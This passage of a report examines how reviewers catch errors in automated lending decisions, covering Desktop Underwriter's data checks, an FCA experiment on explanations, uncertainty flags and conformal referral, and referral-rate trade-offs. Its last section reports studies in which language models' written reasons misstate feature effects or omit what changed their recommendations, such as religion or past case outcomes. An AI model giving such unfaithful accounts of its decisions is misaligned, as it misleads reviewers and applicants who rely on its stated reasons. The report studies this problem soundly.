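Mortgage underwriters have pay records, bank statements and letters from the applicant, so they can check many of the system's reasons against other evidence. In this respect they resemble the evaluators whom reasons helped. But if a loan doesn't qualify for sale, or the lender would face more buyback risk, an underwriter may be unable or unwilling to override the system even after finding an error. Better reasons might then lead to more corrected data and resubmitted files, but few extra overrides.

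A mortgage lender could test this without waiting years for loans to default. It could copy old files, plant errors such as another person's debt in some of them, run them all through its system, and ask underwriters to review the results. Half of the reviews would include reasons. If reasons raised the share of errors that underwriters caught from 40% to 60%, about 100 reviews of faulty files with reasons and 100 without would probably be enough to detect the difference. Twenty underwriters could each review ten faulty files. The lender should mix in files with no errors, because an underwriter who challenged every result would catch every planted error.

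## Does showing the data behind a decision help?

A reviewer can catch some errors by looking at the data a system used. In a large British experiment, a plain list of the data led to better judgments overall than explanations of how an algorithm had used it, but the list was slightly worse for catching wrong figures. The participants were consumers rather than underwriters.

### What can a reviewer's screen show?

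Suppose a system recommends approving a mortgage and shows that it used a monthly income of $7,200. The number alone gives the reviewer little to check. The display is more useful if it also shows that the figure came from the application form, that nobody has verified it, and that a payroll report from last month lists $6,100.

The table lists what a screen could show about each input and which of the four kinds of error each item might expose (wrong input, missing fact, faulty logic or changed conditions).

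| Item on the screen | What it could expose |
|---|---|
| The value | A wrong input, if the reviewer has a document to compare it with |
| Its source | A wrong input, such as a debt from someone else's credit file |
| Its date | An input that used to be right, such as pay from a job the applicant has left |
| Whether anyone verified it | No error directly, but it shows where wrong inputs are more likely |
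| What is missing | A missing fact, if the lender knew to look for it |
| Other applicants' values | An implausible input, and occasionally changed conditions |
| Whether the model used it | A missing fact or faulty logic |

A screen showing the data behind a decision can flag a missing bank statement, because the lender expected one, but not a hospital stay that nobody mentioned. It is also of little help in spotting changed conditions. Banks in Colorado will have to compile much of this data anyway, since from 2027 they must show customers the data behind a refusal.

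Reviewers can misread a label that marks a fact as "not used" by the model. Fannie Mae, for example, leaves medical collections (unpaid medical bills sent to a collection agency) out of Desktop Underwriter's risk assessment. A reviewer who saw "not used" next to a $1,900 medical collection might think the system had overlooked it and count it against the applicant. The label should distinguish facts the model never received from facts its designers left out on purpose.

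### How Desktop Underwriter reports on its data

Desktop Underwriter (DU) returns a findings report with each recommendation. The report summarizes the recommendation and lists the steps the lender must take to finish processing the loan (Fannie Mae, *DU Underwriting Findings Report*, 2022). Many of its messages concern the accuracy of the data rather than how DU weighed them. According to Fannie Mae, one message identifies every credit report that DU evaluated. This could help a reviewer trace a debt that seems to belong to someone else.

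DU can also check income, employment and savings against electronic records from outside companies. In the process described in Fannie Mae's *DU Validation Service Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the lender orders a report and enters the borrower's income. DU then obtains its own copy of the report, calculates the income itself and compares the two figures. Fannie Mae's *DU Validation Service* (2025) lists three possible results:

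- **Validated:** the report supports the lender's figure.
- **Not validated:** the report doesn't fully support it.
- **Unable to validate:** DU couldn't get the report, or the report had too little data.

A reviewer has reason to doubt a figure that DU marks "not validated", but "unable to validate" means only that the evidence is missing. In both cases, DU lists the documents the lender still needs.

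Whatever the result, DU keeps using the lender's figure to produce its recommendation. Suppose the applicant in the earlier example has monthly debt payments of $3,200. The debt-to-income ratio is 44% with an income of $7,200, but 52% with $6,100, which is over DU's usual 50% cap. DU could return Approve/Eligible based on the higher income, and a reviewer who read only that recommendation would miss the accompanying message that DU hadn't validated the income.

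Even a favorable check may cover less than it seems to. Fannie Mae's separate Income Calculator works out self-employment and rental income from tax data that the borrower or lender supplies. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter General Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that the tool protects the lender against calculation mistakes but not against wrong data. Checking the calculation is useful, since Inside Mortgage Finance's *Items Tagged with 'DU'* reported in October 2025 that miscalculated rental income was still one of the most common loan defects. But a reviewer needs to know whether the check covered the arithmetic, the source data or both.

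DU handles missing rent data well. It can count regular rent payments in a borrower's favor, and it sends the lender a message when it does. It also sends a message if it received a bank report but didn't use it, giving the reason, or if a report the lender never ordered could have improved the recommendation. This last message is especially useful because it identifies missing data that might change the result.

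DU may analyze 12 months of bank records. The lender must have access to all of them but has to review only the latest 30 or 60 days. A reviewer who sees only two months of statements might therefore disagree with a favorable result that depends on the previous ten.

A new report can contain old data, so Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter (DU) validation service* tells lenders to check both the report's date and the date on which its information was current. When DU validates employment, it also sets a date by which the loan must close for the lender to keep its protection from buyback claims over that item. For loans entered on or after September 26, Fannie Mae's *DU Version 12.1 September Update* (2026) set this deadline at ten business days after the date of the employment report, a period in which the borrower could still lose the job.

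DU lists possible inconsistencies as "potential red flags", which don't affect its recommendation. The September update grouped these by whether they concern the property or who will live in it, and added a warning that a borrower may not intend to live there. Loans on investment properties are riskier, so a false answer could make the loan look safer than it is. The updated report also counts the flags, but one serious inconsistency can matter more than three minor ones. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Potential Red Flag Messages* is more helpful because it explains what triggers a warning and what the lender should check. A report without flags doesn't mean Fannie Mae has accepted the data.

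### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) is a research note from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending in the United Kingdom. The researchers tested whether different explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes. They recruited 8,860 British adults online and asked them to imagine they had applied for a credit card.

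Each participant judged five applications. For each one, they saw the decision, an explanation, and a profile of the applicant that the researchers told them to treat as true. They then accepted or challenged the decision, or answered that they didn't know. They earned money for correct answers.

The algorithm was a small decision tree that predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Belton and colleagues built it from FCA credit records. It rightly accepted one applicant and rightly refused another. The other three decisions were wrongful refusals:

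- **Wrong input:** the algorithm's data included a debt collection account, but the applicant's profile showed none.
- **Reliance on one feature:** the algorithm refused someone who earned £180,000 and used only 11% of their credit limit, solely because of one debt collection account.
- **Ignored feature:** the algorithm refused someone with a late payment and heavy card use without considering their income of £280,000.

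The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The data listing showed all six inputs available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants, but not how the algorithm had used them. The features explanation showed only the inputs the algorithm had considered for that applicant, how important each one was and whether it helped or hurt the application. The combined explanation added sources and averages to the features explanation. The fourth kind added the exact rule to the combined explanation, such as refusing anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts.

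The table shows the percentage for the data listing and the difference from it, in percentage points, for the other groups.

| | Data listing | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the wrong input | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the ignored feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
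| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Thought they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

In every group, more than 90% of people accepted the two correct decisions, so the data listing didn't just make people challenge everything. The groups that made worse judgments overall were also more confident and more satisfied with the information. A lender that chose a screen by asking its reviewers which they preferred might therefore choose the wrong one.

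For the wrong input, the difference between groups is larger when only challenges made for the right reason are counted. Belton and colleagues asked participants why they had challenged each decision. According to *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), 69% of those who rightly challenged the wrong input after seeing the data listing identified it as a data error, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. About 64% of the whole data listing group therefore both challenged the decision and knew why, compared with about 75% of the features group.

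For the ignored feature, about 31% of the group given the data listing got both parts right, compared with 14% to 16% in the other groups. Knowing the cause matters in lending because wrong inputs and faulty logic call for different responses.

### Why did more explanation lead to worse judgments?

One of Belton and colleagues' two hypotheses is that extra information makes errors harder to spot. In the wrong-input case, the false debt was one of six rows in the data listing but the only row in the other explanations. This fits Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' earlier finding on information overload. But overload doesn't explain the case of reliance on one feature, where the data listing again had six rows and the other explanations had one, yet the people shown the data listing did better. Extensive data didn't overwhelm Lu and Zhang's loan evaluators either.

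The other hypothesis is that people who see how an algorithm decides will check whether it followed its own logic, rather than whether that logic makes sense. Participants could easily confirm that the applicant with a £180,000 income had one debt collection account, and that one is more than 0.5. Adding the rule to the combined explanation reduced correct challenges in this case from 71% to 59%. It also reduced them from 36% to 31% for the ignored feature and from 95% to 93% for the wrong input. The two groups differed only in whether they saw the rule, so this is good evidence that stating it did harm, although it doesn't prove why.

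The wording may also have contributed. Only the data listing included a warning that the algorithm didn't always consider all the information shown. That warning comes close to a hint about the ignored income.

The experiment also can't show which part of the data listing helped. Despite its name, the combined explanation left out every input the algorithm hadn't considered. No group saw all six inputs with a mark next to the ones the algorithm used, which might be the most natural screen for a reviewer. The data listing group may have done better because it saw the strong facts again next to the decision, or because the listing didn't indicate which facts were supposed to matter.

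### Would underwriters get the same results?

The experiment doesn't show that a data listing is better than no explanation, because every group received some explanation. It also used only one example of each error and a much simpler model than many lenders use. Underwriters know more about credit than most consumers, so they might be quicker to question a rule that ignores income. But their task is harder, because they can't assume the applicant's profile is true.

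All the errors were wrongful refusals, so the results don't show whether any of the explanations would help reviewers catch bad approvals, which can cost a lender more. The study also had no cases that depended on a fact missing from the data.

The rightful refusal was also very easy to judge because the applicant had four debt collection accounts, earned £21,117 and used 96% of their credit limit. Someone who challenged a refusal whenever the applicant had a very high income would have judged this case correctly, as well as the case where the system relied on one feature and the case where it ignored a feature. In practice, that habit would lead a reviewer to approve well-paid people who don't repay their debts.

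The usefulness of the data listing could depend on how often reviewers challenge correct refusals. Suppose reviewers see the listing for 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, with the experiment's three kinds of error equally common. At the experiment's rates, they would correct about 73 errors but also challenge up to 6% of the correct refusals, creating up to 54 new errors. If harder cases raised that rate to 12%, they would create 108 new errors, more than they corrected.

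### What should a reviewer see first?

The best display depends partly on which errors a lender expects. Based on the experiment's figures, the features explanation would catch more errors than the data listing only if wrong inputs made up more than about 80% of errors, assuming the other two kinds were equally common. A lender with unreliable data and a well-tested model might have that high a proportion of wrong inputs. Other lenders would probably do better to start with the data listing.

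Fannie Mae's newest report format, described in *New DU Underwriting Findings Report Options* (2026), puts a summary first. The lender sees the recommendation and important closing dates, then the validation results and protection from buyback claims, then a short list of priority actions, and finally the detailed messages. Fannie Mae warns that the short list leaves out some requirements, so lenders still have to read the rest. The format is mainly meant to help lenders close loans faster, so a screen for catching errors might need a different order.

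Such a screen could start with figures that conflict with other evidence, where the conflict could change the recommendation. The system can check this by rerunning the model with the other value. In the earlier example, changing the monthly income from $7,200 to $6,100 takes the debt-to-income ratio over the cap, so that conflict belongs at the top. A $40 discrepancy in a savings balance can probably go lower down. Mortgage lenders can do this less freely with DU, because they would have to resubmit the file each time, and DU warns of possible data manipulation when a file has unusually many resubmissions.

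Next, the reviewer could see a short list of the main facts about the applicant, with their sources and dates. It should include important facts that the model did not use, such as a high income. Full bank histories, averages for other applicants and exact decision rules could stay behind a link. Missing or conflicting data should be visible without opening the link, because reviewers may never open it, just as many of Chan's participants skipped the explanation.

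Reviewers still need to know how much each feature affected the score, or they may count the same fact twice. The lender could show this after the reviewer has recorded an initial view but before the final decision. Wang and colleagues used this order but didn't test whether it made a difference. If the extra step took one minute per file, 40 files a day would take 40 minutes longer. A lender could use planted errors to test whether the extra step is worth the time.

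## How can a system signal that it is unsure?

A system can warn the reviewer that a prediction is unreliable, or send the application to a person instead of deciding it. Either way, the lender needs a way to identify unreliable predictions. A high predicted risk of default doesn't make a prediction unreliable, because the system can be right that an applicant is risky.

### A risky applicant or an uncertain prediction?

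Suppose a system gives two applicants a 40% default risk. The first resembles 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 4,000 defaulted. The second has a thin credit file and resembles only ten, of whom four defaulted. The true default rate for people like the first applicant is almost certainly between 39% and 41%, while a standard 95% confidence interval for people like the second runs from 12% to 74%.

If the break-even risk is 20%, as in the earlier example, a lender that had to decide immediately should refuse both applicants. But it has more to gain from investigating the thin-file applicant, because two years of rent receipts might bring that estimate below 20%. The receipts would probably do little to change an estimate that already rests on a long payment record.

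Statisticians call uncertainty from chance "aleatoric" and uncertainty from lack of knowledge "epistemic". *Unequal Uncertainty* makes this distinction but measures uncertainty with Shannon entropy, which depends only on the predicted probability. Entropy is zero when that probability is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%. Both applicants here have an entropy of 0.97 bits, so a system that flagged high entropy would treat them the same.

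### Checking and correcting the probabilities

Most warnings start from the model's probabilities, so the lender should check those first. It can group past loans by predicted risk and compare each group's prediction with its default rate. If the model predicted a 10% risk for 2,000 loans and 300 of them defaulted, the actual default rate was 15%.

The lender can then correct the probabilities using loans that the model didn't train on. Platt scaling replaces the model's raw score s with 1/(1 + exp(A × s + B)), choosing the numbers A and B that best fit the outcomes. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps instead, and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower risk. It can correct more kinds of error but needs more data.

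A correction that works overall can still fail for some applicants. Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 borrowers had full credit histories and 12% of them (192) defaulted, while 27% of the 400 with thin files (108) did. The corrected figure of 15% is right on average, but the lender would approve thin-file applicants whose true risk is above its 20% limit. The lender therefore needs to check thin files separately.

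### A referral band around the cutoff

A lender with a 20% cutoff might refer applicants with a predicted risk between 15% and 25% to human reviewers and let the system decide the rest. Reviewers' extra information is most likely to change the decision in this band.

For example, suppose a reviewer can divide applicants with a 20% risk into two equal groups, with true risks of 10% and 30%. With the earlier example's gains and losses, the lender would break even on these applicants without the review, but approving only the safer group earns an average of $500 per file reviewed. Dividing applicants with a 6% risk into groups at 3% and 9% earns nothing extra, because the lender should approve both.

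The band of risks that triggers a referral should surround the lender's cutoff. A rule that flagged entropy above 0.9 bits would refer applicants with risks from about 32% to 68%. It would miss someone at 21%, for whom one new fact might change the decision, and flag someone at 60%, whom the lender would almost certainly refuse. Entropy makes more sense in the simplified setting of *Unequal Uncertainty*, where the model predicts whichever outcome is more likely and the cutoff is therefore 50%.

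### Disagreement and unfamiliar cases

A band from 15% to 25% would miss the thin-file applicant with a 40% risk. To find such cases, a lender can train 20 models, each on a different random sample of its past loans, and run every application through all of them. The predictions for the well-documented applicant might range from 37% to 43%, and those for the thin-file applicant from 15% to 65%. If the lender refers files whose predictions fall on both sides of its cutoff, only the thin-file applicant goes to a reviewer.

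The models can also agree on a wrong prediction, since they are all trained on the same lender's past borrowers. A separate check flags applications unlike any in the training data. The system puts the features on a common scale and measures how far each past loan is from its nearest neighbors. It flags a new application if its distance from the nearest past loans is greater than 99% of those distances. This might catch a high earner who has just arrived from abroad with no credit history, or a monthly income of $7,200 entered as $72,000.

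When a system uses hundreds of features, many ordinary applicants will look unusual in some respect. A check for unusual applications can also miss a change in the economy, because applications may look the same as before while the chance of repayment has changed. This seems to have happened with auto loans early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Conformal prediction: a worked example

Conformal prediction converts a model's predictions into sets of possible outcomes, with a guarantee about how often the sets contain the true one. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). A lender that wants the sets to be right 90% of the time could follow the standard procedure in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025):

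1. Take 999 past loans with known outcomes that the model didn't train on.
2. Score each loan as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. If the model predicted a 10% default risk, the loan scores 0.10 if the borrower repaid and 0.90 if the borrower defaulted.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 900th. Suppose it is 0.70.
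4. For each new applicant, keep every outcome that would score 0.70 or less, meaning every outcome with a probability of at least 0.30.

| Predicted default risk | Probability of repayment | Outcomes kept | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 88% | Repay | The system approves |
| 25% | 75% | Repay | The system approves |
| 40% | 60% | Repay and default | A person reviews the file |
| 75% | 25% | Default | The system refuses |

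The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a less accurate model has to refer more people. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 999 borrowers, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the set contains the true outcome.

### What the guarantee leaves out

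The 90% target is an average over all applicants, including those the system refers. A set that contains both outcomes can't be wrong, so every error occurs in an automated decision. If the system refers 400 of 1,000 applicants, the 100 errors the target allows could all be among the other 600, an error rate of 17%.

The sets also don't account for the cost of mistakes. The applicant with a 25% risk gets "repay" alone, even though the lender loses money on average on loans with a risk above 20%. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the relationship between such guarantees and the goals of the person deciding is unclear. A reviewer who sees "repay or default" doesn't learn which is more likely, so the lender should show the probability too.

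When defaults are rare, the system can meet the target while missing most of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would default. If the sets contain the true outcome for 880 of the 900 repayers and only 20 of the 100 defaulters, they contain it for 90% of all applicants.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem in data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, 22% of whom defaulted. With a 90% target, the prediction sets included "default" for only 57.7% of the defaulters. Calculating a separate threshold for each outcome raised this to 90.3%.

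Separate thresholds lead to more referrals. If 99 of the 999 past borrowers defaulted, the lender would use the 90th smallest score among those 99. If that score were 0.92, the lender would keep "default" for anyone with a risk of at least 8%, so the applicant at 12% would now go to a reviewer. Across Singh and colleagues' 15 datasets, which also covered subjects such as medicine and fraud, separate thresholds raised the average referral rate from 12.5% to 38.3%. The threshold for defaults is less stable when it is based on few examples, and Singh and colleagues recommend special methods when there are fewer than 50.

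Selective labels weaken the guarantee further, because the 999 loans come from people the lender approved, while new applicants include people it would have refused. Training only on accepted applicants also makes the underlying model's predictions for new applicants less accurate, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes. Changing economic conditions can weaken the guarantee too. If the threshold comes from a year of low unemployment, the prediction set may contain the true outcome much less than 90% of the time in a recession. The lender can update the threshold as loans finish, but defaults may take years to appear.

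### Do people use displayed confidence well?

People respond to a system's stated confidence. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, they relied on the AI more when its confidence was high. But their decisions may not improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which confidence scores changed how much people relied on the AI but didn't improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also describes a study in which people accepted fewer answers overall when the wording was hedged, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

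*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence. The researchers recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real applications from the lender Home Credit, ten under each of five conditions. In one condition they saw no AI output, and in another they saw the AI's probability. In the other three, they saw only whether its score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. They earned $0.10 for each correct decision.

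The specialists did best when they saw only whether the probability score was above 50%. They were 6 percentage points more accurate than without AI, and 4 points more accurate and about 7% faster than with the full score. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let them choose, more than half preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the full score.

Withholding the probability helped because the specialists didn't combine it correctly with their own judgment. A plain yes or no led more of them to follow the AI, which was nearly always the best policy because they had no useful information that it lacked. An underwriter may have such information, such as news of a hospital stay, and then needs to know whether the score failed narrowly or by a wide margin. The 50% threshold suited an experiment in which both kinds of error counted equally, but a lender with a 20% break-even risk would need a different threshold.

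In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied fact-checking, a task where human judgment added to the AI's. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones along with its probability estimate. Hiding the estimate in these cases made no statistically significant difference. When people had to decide every case, a three-level signal like a traffic light worked about as well as the exact probability.

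That result supports referring uncertain cases to a reviewer more than it supports any particular way of displaying uncertainty. But unlike a fact-checker, an underwriter can't look up the answer, because it depends on whether the applicant will repay. Referring an uncertain loan therefore helps only if the reviewer can investigate the source of the uncertainty.

### Who gets flagged?

The system is likely to flag uncertainty more often for people with little credit history, including many low-income and minority applicants. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit records from a database of 50 million Americans to test how well a widely used credit score predicted default among mortgage applicants. To include people whose applications failed, they checked whether those people fell seriously behind on other debts, such as credit cards and auto loans, within two years.

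On the same ranking measure used in the earlier comparison of credit models, the score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes. Its accuracy was 72% for people with one or two credit accounts and 85% for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

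Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave the groups equal weight in training and added data on payday loans, but the gap in accuracy between groups barely changed. Differences in the credit files themselves, such as fewer accounts or past defaults, explained about half of the gap. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for each group cut the differences in approval rates by up to half.

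Recalibration alone therefore won't remove most of this uncertainty. The lender needs better information about the applicant, which is a good reason to have a reviewer ask for rent or bank records.

Thin files don't always lead to poor predictions. In one dataset in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), a model was 84.0% accurate on thin-file borrowers and 86.9% accurate on all borrowers, and its probabilities were almost as well calibrated for the thin-file group. Only 2.4% of that group defaulted, compared with 14.1% overall, so these borrowers may not resemble thin-file applicants elsewhere. A lender should measure the uncertainty in its own thin files before flagging them all as uncertain.

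### Withhold the prediction or add a warning?

*Unequal Uncertainty* compares two ways of handling a flagged prediction under British law. With "selective abstention", the lender hides the prediction and the reviewer decides without it. With "selective friction", the reviewer sees the prediction beside a yellow flag.

Neither is likely to count as direct discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, because model uncertainty isn't a close enough stand-in for a trait such as race. Indirect discrimination is the greater risk. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

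If a lender withheld predictions for 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% of everyone else, applicants in that group would more often wait for a manual review, and their results would depend more on which loan officer they got. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that this is enough to show disadvantage. The lender would then have to explain why it didn't use a less harmful alternative, such as recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups or adding a flag.

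Selective friction is easier to defend because every applicant goes through the same process and the reviewer still has the information in the prediction. But it could be unlawful if the flags led to biased decisions. The most worrying case is when a reviewer, because of the flag, refuses an applicant whom the model would approve. A lender would have to compare override rates across groups to detect this.

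The legal preference for flags seems reasonable, but their practical advantage is less certain. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, showing people uncertain predictions had almost no benefit, so hiding them may lose little. Different thresholds for different groups may also be a poor alternative, since a lender that used race to set them might face a claim of direct discrimination. The legal argument doesn't transfer directly to the United States, where Regulation B no longer supports disparate-impact liability.

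*Unequal Uncertainty* also warns that British data protection law may give lenders an incentive to add a flag and a reviewer who always agrees with the model, because they avoid the safeguards for automated decisions if this counts as meaningful human involvement. The paper recommends recording the model's uncertainty, whether the system raised a flag, and whether the reviewer agreed and why.

### How many files should the system refer?

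*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in businesses, points out that a referral rate does not measure what happens to the referred cases. Suppose a system handles 10,000 applications, and reviewers override 40% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. The table shows how widening the referral band could affect the number of errors.

| Files referred | System errors among them | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net reduction in errors |
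|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 550 | 220 | 245 | −25 |

The widest uncertainty band contains the most errors, but reviewers also overturn so many correct outputs within it that the total number of errors rises. The narrowest band misses more errors. A lender can find a suitable width by starting with a narrow band and checking whether reviewers improve the decisions on files at its edge.

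Staffing also limits how many applications the system can refer. If 1,000 applications arrive each day, the system refers 20% of them and each reviewer can handle 20 a day, ten reviewers have no spare capacity. They couldn't clear the backlog from a busy spell. At the 38.3% referral rate in Singh and colleagues' tests, the lender would need at least 20 reviewers.

Singh and colleagues warn that large numbers of referrals can tire reviewers and increase their error rate. They estimate that, under their standard assumptions, referral still saves money if reviewers are wrong less than 18% of the time. On the Taiwanese card data, referral cut expected losses by 13.6% compared with a simple cutoff. But their main calculations assume that reviewers are always right, which is impossible when repayment depends partly on chance. A more cautious version of their method referred an average of 71.9%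 of cases, which would leave a lender with little automation.

Calibrating a model's probabilities can change the reviewers' workload. In Singh and colleagues' results for gradient-boosted models with separate thresholds, Platt scaling left the referral rate at about 34%, while isotonic regression raised it to 46%. A lender should recheck its referral rate whenever it recalibrates the model.

### Saying why the system is unsure

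A reviewer who sees a yellow flag knows to look at the file but not where to look. Each cause of uncertainty calls for a different check.

| Why the system raised the flag | What the reviewer could do |
|---|---|
| The predicted risk is close to the cutoff | Look for relevant facts that the model didn't use |
| The applicant has a thin file | Ask for rent, bank or employment records |
| Several models disagree | Check the features that pull their predictions apart |
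| The application is unlike past loans | Check for typing errors, then consider whether the model suits this applicant |

If a system flags a case as uncertain without explaining why, a reviewer might spend ten minutes rechecking an income figure when the real problem is that the applicant has only one credit account. The reviewer might also treat the flag as evidence against the applicant, although someone with little credit history can be very likely to repay.

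Explaining why a system is unsure may not change how people respond. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty reported about the same confidence and reliance as people who received an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Schauer and Schnurr registered a more relevant experiment in *Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). It compares certainty scores with and without explanations in a fictional credit-scoring task.

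Pointing to the uncertain part of an answer can also discourage people from checking the rest. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. When the display showed the uncertainty of each step in the model's reasoning, participants did fewer web searches and checked fewer of the links provided. When it highlighted uncertain words, they agreed with the model more often. Neither display reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard for laypeople.

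A loan flag could also draw a reviewer's attention away from other errors. A reviewer who sees "thin file" may collect rent records and overlook a wrong income figure that the system treated as certain. Naming a document to request and keeping the usual data checks for every referred file would reduce that risk.

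## Can a language model's written reasons be relied on in a loan file?

A reviewer can use a language model's written reasons to find and check facts in a loan file, but shouldn't treat them as a reliable account of why the model recommended a decision. In tests published in 2026, a model's reasons often omitted details that had changed its recommendation. The problem is smaller when other software estimates the risk and applies the lender's rules, and the language model only describes the results.

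### What do lenders use language models for?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. In underwriting, it could read documents (for example, to find the monthly income on a pay stub), check whether a file meets the conditions for approval, draft a credit memo (the written case for or against a loan) or recommend a decision. Models that work as agents can also take actions, such as ordering a report.

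Vendors promise more automation than most lenders use. *Digital Mortgage 2026 showcase* (Martinez, 2026) described technology companies presenting AI tools for automating entire workflows at an industry event in September 2026. Two months earlier, *Mortgage lenders slow to deploy AI, despite being a priority* (McNamara, 2026) reported that more than 80% of lenders were evaluating AI tools but only 17% had them in live production. *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) described AI agents that helped lenders cut application times and handle routine servicing. There appears to be no reliable public count of lenders that let a language model draft credit memos or recommend decisions.

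Few lenders are likely to use a language model alone to estimate risk. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that this isn't standard practice, and that language models typically predict less accurately than established credit models on tabular data. Language models are better suited to extracting information from text for another model to use.

### How does a written reason differ from a reason code?

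A reason code comes from a fixed calculation, so a validator can rerun it on the same application and get the same code. A language model generates a plausible sentence, but nothing guarantees that the sentence matches what produced the recommendation.

This is a risk even when a separate credit model makes the recommendation and the language model only explains it. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at identifying on their own which features mattered most to a credit model.

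A language model may misstate the reasons for a credit decision even when it is given the right features. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model, calculated feature attributions and passed the four most influential features to phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. In one case they audited, the text described three of the four as raising the applicant's risk when they had lowered it. A reviewer who believed the text would have mistaken the applicant's strengths for weaknesses. One case with an old model doesn't establish an error rate, but it supports their advice to check the text after the model generates it. Software could confirm that every factor in the text is one of the features supplied and that its direction is correct.

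Written reasons can also vary between runs, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 310 refund, warranty and claim requests through DeepSeek V4.1 Flash four times each. The model approved 65 of them in some runs but not in others. A reviewer who saw only one run could not tell that the next might go the other way. If a model approves an application half of the time, six runs have a 97% chance of revealing the inconsistency.

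A lender can turn off this randomness in a model it runs itself. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did so with small open models and got the same choice every time in 1,264 repeated tests. But a repeatable answer to a close case may still be arbitrary, because a slightly different prompt could change it.

### Do the stated reasons match what changed the recommendation?

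Researchers can test a model's written reasons by changing one detail of an application and, if the decision changes, checking whether the reasons mention that detail. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models this way on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses gave religion as a reason. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and acceptable for the other.

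Gemma 3 27B favored applications that signaled proficiency in English, by 4.8 points, and those with a formal tone, by 4.4 points, also mostly without giving these as reasons. The effects are small, the models date from 2025, and some of the edits may have changed more than the researchers intended. But checking the documents wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the debt-to-income ratio was correct in both versions.

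Newer models have similar weaknesses. Yao and colleagues showed models 65 close cases, each with three similar past cases. They then changed the recorded decisions on the past cases from "deny" to "approve" without changing the facts.

| Model | Change in approval rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 |
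| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not statistically significant) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not statistically significant) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not statistically significant) |

In one case, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek refused all six times when the past decisions were denials and approved all six times when they were approvals. One sampled reason for approval cited the policy on faulty amenities and didn't mention the past cases. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

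The largest models mostly ignored the recorded decisions, but the facts of the past cases still affected them. With the decisions removed, all six Claude and GPT models had approval rates 13 to 41 points lower when the past cases were strong than when they were weak. A lender that shows a model strong past loan files for reference could make an ordinary applicant look weak by comparison. The models were not making loan decisions, and the effects would probably be smaller on clear-cut cases.

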